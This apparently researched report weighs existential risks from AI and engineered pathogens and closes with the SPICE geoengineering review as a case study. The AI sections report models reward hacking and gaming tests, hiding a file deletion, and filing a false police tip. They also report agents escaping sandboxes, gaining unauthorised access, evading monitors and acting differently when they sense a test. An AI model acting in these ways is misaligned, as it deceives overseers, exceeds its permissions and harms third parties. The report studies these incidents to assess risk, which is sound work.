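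Hacking tests are unusual because they reward persistence and trickery, and because testers switch off the safeguards in the models' public versions. But on 9 October Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during other evaluations and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

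Reports from ordinary users suggest that most failures are small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, but nobody has verified the complaints. They also can't be used to estimate how common failures are, because people seldom post about agents that follow instructions.

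### How often agents cheat

Many of these incidents involved reward hacking, or passing the checks on a task without doing it properly. Controlled tests give a better idea of how common it is. Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and ran each variant five times. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

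| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences near the top therefore mean little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Two of Google's models are nearly 55 points apart, which suggests that capable AI does not inevitably cheat and that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

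Low scores are less reassuring if a model behaves well because it recognises a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least, showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. The system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the British tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested.

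Cheating also makes capability tests less accurate, because a model that passes a difficult test by cheating may appear more skilled than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the institute's hacking tests used shortcuts or forbidden actions.

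Learning to cheat in small training exercises can lead a model to much more serious misconduct. Anthropic tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. It then put the model into simulated incidents, with another AI simulating the outside world. The model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked simulated companies, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

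Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat was only a partial remedy, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Agents who had seen a successful cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% of those who had seen no earlier work). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

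These results give less reason to expect that one check will catch what another missed. A company that uses agents to supervise other agents cannot assume that the agents will fail independently, especially if they can all read the same messages.

### METR's judgement that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering February to July, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers, that known misalignment would probably do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also relies on monitoring to prevent much of the harm if these judgements are wrong. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

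Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July, but they believed this mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

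The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments did not change their conclusions.

People who think the danger is exaggerated can fairly cite this review, because independent specialists who had seen unpublished material still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low after a summer of alarming incidents. METR's conclusion offers little support for banning the models that were on sale in July.

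People who favour a halt can point out that METR attributed the low risk to the models' inability to do harm. That protection lasts only until the models improve, and AI companies are spending enormous sums to improve them. If the risk were low because of safeguards and alignment training, it might stay low as capabilities grew. The review therefore offers some reassurance about the models of July 2026 but very little about later ones.

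METR reached similar conclusions about a related danger, that AI might take over AI research and make it move too fast for anyone to manage. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

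### What experts estimate

Nobody can calculate the probability of extinction from AI the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire, so researchers ask experts for their opinions. Two of the best-known exercises took place before the events of 2026.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. A different group of respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The outcome cannot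 be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so these answers are better read as signs of serious concern than as careful probabilities. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to reply.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a more demanding method, which the Forecasting Research Institute tried in 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, debated for months and had incentives to persuade one another. They defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Debate did little to close the gap. Skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical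 Olympiad in 2025, and the same superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at about 2%, compared with the specialists' 9% or so.

Opinion has probably shifted since then. In September, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the recent incidents and the apparent acceleration of progress had led a number of researchers and industry leaders to favour slowing AI development soon. This is evidence that concern has grown among prominent people, but they are not a representative sample of the field.

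The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February, gives no single figure for how likely a loss of control is and concludes that experts disagree widely about it. It found that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. It also warned that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. The summer's incidents have not overturned this assessment, and METR reached a similar one in October.

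### AI as a normal technology

The most developed case against treating AI as an exceptional danger is *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades, through people and institutions.

They separate the invention of a method from its later use. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and a code editor built on one as an example of a product. Some people then use the editor to make simple apps, and much later society may reorganise around software tailored to each person. Every stage takes time, and progress at the first does not guarantee progress at the others. Hospitals, courts and power companies are especially slow to adopt new tools because their mistakes can cause serious harm.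 Societies would therefore have years to notice problems and respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system may be very good at planning and still be unable to do much harm if it has no access to money, weapons or important machinery. They think people can limit this power with familiar methods such as audits, restricted permissions and ways to shut a system down, and that companies have good reason to use them because unreliable systems are bad for business. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative.

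Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm from any source. Email filters, for example, block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few points of failure. A reviewer in the law journal Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

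They have since defended the position. In a May 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they argued that no level of capability would bring sudden effects on society. They published a companion guide in September and are expanding the paper into a book.

Findings reported in 2026 support their account of economic change. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code faster does not speed up testing and approval, or increase demand for software, to the same degree.

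But slow adoption offers little protection from attackers or from accidents inside AI companies, because attackers and escaped agents don't need institutions to cooperate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and no hospital or bank had to adopt them first. The attack on HAWK also had an immediate effect, and the designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

The year's record is also mixed on whether people can keep power from AI systems. Agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems and the Medicare portal that nobody had granted them, so capable systems can sometimes take power that people have withheld. However, they gained only limited power, and people regained control. The repairs were much like those that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Anthropic isolated its tests more securely, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, and added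 a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they happen. It acknowledged that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. The incidents therefore support these remedies more strongly than they support the expectation that companies will apply them before something goes wrong.

To prevent an existential catastrophe, resilience would have to stop a smaller failure before it grew into a fatal one. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the slow diffusion of AI to allow time for that, so the accidents that occurred before any diffusion are the strongest evidence against their view.

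### From present models to stronger ones

Sceptics of AI risk have argued for years that survivable failures would come before fatal ones. According to a 2019 interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, AI will probably fail in lesser ways before it fails in "extinction-level ways", and people will presumably learn from this. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote the interview in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey written against the sceptics, and object that nobody knows how quickly AI will improve or how it might fail.

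So far, smaller AI failures have come first, as Shah expected. They were numerous, many became public within months, and they did little harm compared with the disasters people fear. This weakens any claim that the first serious AI accident must be one from which humanity cannot recover.

Learning from them has been harder. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after noticing reward hacking. In April, it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. The July incidents still happened, and Anthropic suspects that flawed environments were partly responsible. Its automated monitors had correctly flagged some of these, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

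The incidents are also a biased sample, because people can only study the ones they detect, which excludes any that a model successfully concealed. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in its four hacking incidents. This is mildly encouraging, but even if 30% of such incidents involved concealment, four in a row without it would happen about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

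Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) see the summer's events as a step towards the disaster predicted in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their essay, which has the same title and marks a year since the book, describes swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat, acquired resources and chose leaders. However, most of the recorded behaviour came from agents trying to pass a test or finish a job, and Anthropic says that its models never deviated from attempting the exercise they were given. There is little sign that the agents had a lasting aim of taking power.

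A narrow aim may be dangerous in a stronger system. An agent that breaks into a company to improve its test score does limited damage if it is a mediocre hacker, but with the same motive it could do a great deal if it is far better than any human defender. But a stronger model might also understand more clearly that its developers did not want this, and training might make it care. Cotra calls the science of this risk "nascent" and notes that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. Testers would need to see how a much stronger model behaves when it believes that it could undermine human control and that nobody is watching, and they have no reliable way to arrange that safely.

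## What does the evidence on biotechnology hazards show?

Biological disasters have a much longer history than AI accidents. Laboratories have leaked dangerous microbes, governments have turned them into weapons, and a few small groups have attacked people with them. Natural pandemics have been far deadlier. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and Europe recovered. Writers on existential risk mostly worry about a pathogen unlike any in this record, so the record can only partly show how dangerous biotechnology is.

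### Four hazards

Laboratory accidents are the best-documented hazard. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing within a year of the end of the 2003 epidemic, though health authorities contained it each time. The virus that caused the 1977 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 700,000 people, closely matched strains from around 1950. Someone had presumably kept it in a freezer, and it could have escaped from a laboratory or a badly made vaccine. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin of covid-19.

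A laboratory accident could kill a very large number of people. But a natural virus that leaks from a laboratory is no deadlier than it was in nature, and no natural disease has come close to wiping out humanity. Accidents could threaten human survival only if laboratories held something much worse than natural diseases.

Deliberate attacks have so far killed few people. In 1984, a religious commune in Oregon contaminated salad bars and gave 751 people food poisoning. In 2001, someone posted anthrax to targets in the United States, killing five people and sickening 17 (Warmbrod, 2023, *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*). The FBI concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025), a review from the University of Birmingham, notes that such attackers have mostly used natural or slightly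 modified agents. Nobody has deliberately started a pandemic, so the claim that a small group could do so is an inference from what skilled scientists can do. Even if a group did start one with a known pathogen, it would probably fall well short of causing extinction, because some people would be immune, isolated or lucky.

Research that makes pathogens more dangerous could weaken that reassurance. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Natural H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily from person to person. The experiments showed that researchers can give a virus a dangerous ability that its natural relatives lack, but not that the new versions would spread among people or stay as deadly if they did. None of the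 ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died of it.

People usually call this "gain-of-function" research, but Warmbrod notes that the field has no agreed definition of the term. Some scientists want a complete moratorium, some would ban only certain experiments, and others would allow most of them under strict safety rules. The argument for taking extinction seriously is that a malicious designer might try to make a pathogen that kills everyone, whereas evolution has no tendency to produce one. No one knows whether a pathogen could be both lethal enough and contagious enough to do this.

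Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in known life. Many of these molecules could come in two forms, like left and right hands, but every known organism uses the same form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror life, warned against it in the journal Science. Immune systems detect microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without meeting much resistance. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably fail to recognise it too.

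Adamala and her co-authors thought making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a large investment. Chemists have made individual mirror proteins, and laboratory studies suggest that parts of the immune system respond poorly to mirror molecules, but how a whole organism would behave can only be inferred. It might grow too slowly to be dangerous because it could not digest much of what ordinary bacteria eat. Adamala and her co-authors think it could find enough food, and recommend that nobody create one unless strong evidence shows it would be safe. Of the four hazards, this one has the clearest route to extinction, since it could attack crops and wild ecosystems as well as people and might be impossible to remove from the soil.

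### What AI adds for beginners

Most of the recent evidence concerns whether AI gives dangerous abilities to people who lack them. Researchers call this "uplift", meaning how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with their best alternative.

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical questions about laboratory methods and why virology experiments go wrong. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them. Scores have risen since, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported 56% for Claude Mythos 5. These results show that models know a great deal of virology, but not that a model could guide someone through an attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a more recent model, makes the same distinction.

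In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI models help beginners with biology problems on a computer. ("Dual use" describes knowledge or tools that serve both beneficial and harmful ends.) They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments problems from eight collections, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The answers from those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. Expert scores were available for four of the collections, and the beginners with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not making full use of the models' abilities.

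Results were very different in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The trial gave 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and received no instructions beyond the aim of each task.

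Half of the participants could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. These were at first Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and related models, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added when they came out in August. On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

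The people with AI did somewhat better on the easier parts. About 69% of them succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they got further through the intermediate steps of nearly every task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect that would matter if many people tried.

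### Why models can score well and help little

An expert who writes a test question has already identified the problem, chosen the right terms and left out irrelevant details. A beginner has to do this alone, often without realising that something has gone wrong, and may not recognise a bad answer. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, presumably because watching someone perform a technique makes it easier to copy. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

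An improvement in one step is also hard to detect when people must complete several difficult steps. If AI had raised the success rate for growing cells from 55% to 69% and changed nothing else, the share of people completing all three central tasks would have risen from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one more person in a group of 76.

The models also gave bad advice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials for the DNA assembly task. In their final attempts, 27 used the wrong materials and another four chose the wrong technique. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded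 if they had all started with a workable plan. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who got the plan right may also have been better in the laboratory, but it suggests that poor advice was a large part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and think a new trial could find more uplift.

### What developers report about newer models

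AI companies now treat some of their models as dangerous in biology. In August 2026, OpenAI placed its updated GPT-5.6 models in the "High" capability category for biology and chemistry and kept the safeguards for that category. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model passes the first if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It passes the second if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

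Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having passed the first threshold, though it says this is hard to establish with full confidence. It judged that the model did not reach the second, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Its strongest evidence came from an exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist who had a doctorate with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease expert beat all three teams that had one. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

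Only six teams took part and all of them used the model, so nobody knows how the generalists would have done without it. But the exercise suggests that AI can narrow the gap between a good biologist and a specialist, a possibility the Active Site trial could not test. Other results were less alarming. In a separate trial, five teams without specialist expertise planned catastrophic attacks, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas, made overconfident plans and sometimes carried out a request after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic could not test any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

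Later models have improved gradually. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reached the same two conclusions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results for the November model from an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not cross the second threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would count as crossing it. He also doubts that Anthropic's method would detect a crossing in advance.

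These reports are also a reason to focus less on complete beginners. A person with years of laboratory training has fewer gaps for AI to fill and is more likely to notice its mistakes. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), in September Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for biological research that the company found concerning, and it blocked them. Worrying research does not prove that anyone planned to cause harm, but a trial of undergraduates is little evidence of what trained scientists could do.

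### Genomes designed by AI

Chatbots mostly give people access to existing knowledge. Other models learn from DNA sequences, much as language models learn from text, and can propose new sequences. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported the first working virus genomes designed by AI. Their Evo models produced new versions of a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. This phage has only 11 genes and is harmless to people. They tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 worked. Some outgrew the natural virus, and a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to it.

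Experts disagree about how far this approach could go. The biologist Craig Venter told MIT Technology Review that he would have grave concerns if anyone tried it with smallpox or anthrax. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data, but this protects less well once other people can download a model and train it further. The approach may not extend far, however, because a bacterium such as E. coli has nearly a thousand times as much DNA as the phage, and the success rate was only about 5% even for a tiny virus that scientists have studied for decades. The team could test hundreds of designs on dishes of bacteria in a few days, but nobody could run such tests on people, and results in animals are an uncertain guide, as the ferret experiments show.

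In early 2025, *Responsible AI in biotechnology* described experts as divided on whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen, and found no public tests of how easily people could misuse biological design tools. The phage work shows that AI can write a small, working viral genome, but not whether it could design a virus that is both deadly and contagious in humans.

### The case for doubt

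Sceptics often appeal to tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Someone without these skills may not be able to carry out virology work from a written protocol alone. The low completion rates in the Active Site trial fit this view well.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. People can learn to handle basic equipment and follow a procedure in weeks or months, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only the basic skills, which are widespread, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022. The trial's results partly support both views. More than half of the beginners without AI managed to grow human cells,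 which the trial's designers had expected to be difficult, but fewer than 7% finished the central tasks in eight weeks, even with equipment and materials provided. Real attackers would have to obtain their own equipment and materials, but they could take longer than eight weeks.

Past weapons programmes are another reason for doubt. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with thousands of members, plenty of money and several trained scientists, repeatedly tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s. As far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody, and the anthrax came from a harmless vaccine strain. The cult then turned to a chemical weapon, sarin, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, government programmes in the Second World War also had trouble choosing strains, producing them in quantity, keeping them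 stable and spreading them.

Better advice might have prevented some of these failures. A knowledgeable adviser could have told Aum that its anthrax was harmless, and AI may now be able to give that sort of advice. But secrecy, poor management and fear of the leader also damage a weapons programme, and a chatbot will not necessarily fix them. Old military programmes are also an imperfect comparison, because armies wanted weapons they could store and aim. A contagious pathogen would spread without being stored or aimed, though few governments would want a weapon that could spread back and kill their own people.

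The last objection is that hardly anyone wants to kill at random on this scale. Most terrorists have political aims that a pandemic would wreck, and people who want to commit a massacre usually choose guns or bombs. This is probably one reason the record is so short. But Aum's leaders did want mass death, and if the FBI was right about Ivins, an expert with a security clearance can become an attacker.

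The rarity of people who would want to release a pandemic virus also offers less protection as more people become able to make one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30,000 people could make such a virus and that one in a million of them would want to release it. The chance that at least one such person exists is about 3%. If AI raised the number of capable people to 3 million and the motive stayed just as rare, that chance would be about 95%.

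### What forecasters expect

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the Active Site results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of the beginners with AI would complete the central tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, at 16%. So people who knew laboratory work well generally underestimated how hard beginners would find it.

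The same people estimated the chance that, in 2028, humans would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the results. If the risk stayed at 0.2% a year, the chance of at least one such outbreak by 2100 would be about 14%. The forecasters expected AI to become more helpful slowly, predicting that 11% of beginners would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2030. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine that AI had made success five times as likely, their estimate of the risk in 2028 only roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

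Estimates of extinction risk are much less consistent. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that also produced the estimates for AI, the median specialist gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. The two groups were far closer on the chance that such a pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity, which the median specialist put at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.8%. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at one in 30 over the next century. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely an enormous pandemic would be to end humanity, which no experiment has tested. A government could justify heavy spending on preventing pandemics without resolving this disagreement.

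### The benefits of the same research

Much of this work also saves lives. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019, and phages like those that Evo designed may one day treat such infections. The harmless virus that the Active Site beginners tried to make belongs to a family that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. Warmbrod describes how scientists used rapid genome sequencing to track covid-19 across borders and guide the response.

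Safeguards therefore hinder some legitimate work. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's filters, which had been stopping too much of this work, so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still barred dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology, where some researchers most need help. Anthropic now lets biomedical organisations apply for a version with fewer restrictions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

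The balance of risks and benefits varies greatly among the hazards. Blocking virology in general would slow the search for vaccines and treatments. Supporters of the bird flu experiments said the results would help health authorities spot dangerous strains in the wild, but critics doubted that this benefit justified the risk. Giving up mirror bacteria would sacrifice much less, because chemists can make mirror molecules for medicines without creating a living mirror cell.

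### How biology differs from AI

Training one of the most capable AI models takes billions of dollars' worth of chips and electricity, so only a few companies can do it. A biology laboratory costs far less. Universities, companies and hospitals run many thousands of them, and some amateurs have built their own. An agreement among a handful of organizations could therefore cover most frontier AI training, but not most work in biology laboratories. Making a mirror bacterium is an exception for now, because it would take a lot of money and rare skill.

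People also have better prospects of defending themselves against a pathogen than against a hostile superintelligence. A virus can evolve, but it cannot study its opponents' plans or copy itself onto their computers. Vaccines, cleaner indoor air and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would each help against many pathogens, including unforeseen ones. Regulators authorised the first covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. That was fast, but too slow to save millions of people, and a deadlier virus could kill many of the workers who make vaccines, treat patients and keep the power on. Mirror bacteria would be even harder to fight, since no vaccine or antibiotic could protect every species that people need for food.

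## Can responsible innovation stop a dangerous project?

Vaccines, filters and monitoring deal with a dangerous pathogen or AI model after someone has made it. Responsible innovation is meant to work earlier, while people can still decide not to go ahead. In 2012, a team of British scientists cancelled a geoengineering trial partway through a responsible innovation review. AI companies now have their own review processes, but they have much stronger reasons to carry on than those scientists did.

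### The SPICE project

SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, began in 2010. Three British research councils gave a group of universities about £1.6 million to study whether spraying particles into the stratosphere could cool the Earth, as large volcanic eruptions do. Most of the work was laboratory tests and climate modelling, but the engineers also wanted an outdoor trial. They planned to float a balloon 1 km above a disused airfield in Norfolk, run a hose up to it and spray a little water. They wanted to know how a long hose would behave in the wind, because a working system would have to reach about 20 km.

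The water would have harmed nobody. People objected to the trial because it might lead to geoengineering, which could disrupt rainfall, give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels, or start disputes over who controls the temperature. EPSRC, one of the three councils, therefore required the trial to pass a stage-gate, in which an independent panel would judge it against five criteria before the engineers could go ahead.

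Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, who devised the four dimensions of responsible innovation, worked alongside the SPICE project. According to Fondazione Bassetti (2013), an Italian foundation that studies responsibility in innovation, the stage-gate was based on those dimensions, and the project helped the three scholars develop their thinking. SPICE is weaker evidence than an independent test because the framework's own designers were demonstrating it.

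The panel met in June 2011 and reached these conclusions:

| What the team had to show | Panel's conclusion |
|---|---|
| It had identified the trial's risks and could keep them acceptable | Passed |
| The trial complied with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| It had a clear way to explain the project's nature and purpose | More work needed |
| It had described the technology's possible uses and effects, and would keep them under review | More work needed |
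| It had ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought | More work needed |

SPICE met the safety and legal requirements, which are all an ordinary review would have covered. The stage-gate delayed the trial over its purpose, its possible consequences and the public's views.

In mid-September the team announced the trial at the British Science Festival, and environmental campaigners began to organise against it. Later that month the research councils postponed it so that the team could do the extra work. In May 2012, Matthew Watson, the Bristol scientist who led SPICE, announced that the team had cancelled the trial. He said there were no rules for outdoor geoengineering experiments, and he worried about a conflict of interest because people connected with the project had applied for a patent on similar technology. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

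The review was only partly responsible for this. The panel never rejected the trial, and the five criteria did not mention patents. But the panel's questions delayed the trial, which gave the scientists time to think about who might own the technology and who would regulate it. A full consultation might even have ended in approval. In *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*, Nick Pidgeon and colleagues (2013) found that nearly all the members of the public they spoke to were willing to let the trial proceed, although very few were comfortable with using the technology.

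### Why SPICE was easy to stop

The research councils were paying for the trial, so they could delay it without a new law or a court order. Little money was at stake, and the scientists could carry on with the rest of their project. No rival was about to launch a similar balloon, so the scientists lost almost nothing by waiting eight months.

Even then, the review came late. The councils set conditions for the trial and asked whether the team was ready to fly its balloon after they had judged research on spraying particles worthwhile and funded the project. This hardly mattered for SPICE, because the trial was a small part of the project and easy to remove. It would matter much more if a company had spent billions of dollars on a data centre before anyone reviewed the model it planned to train there.

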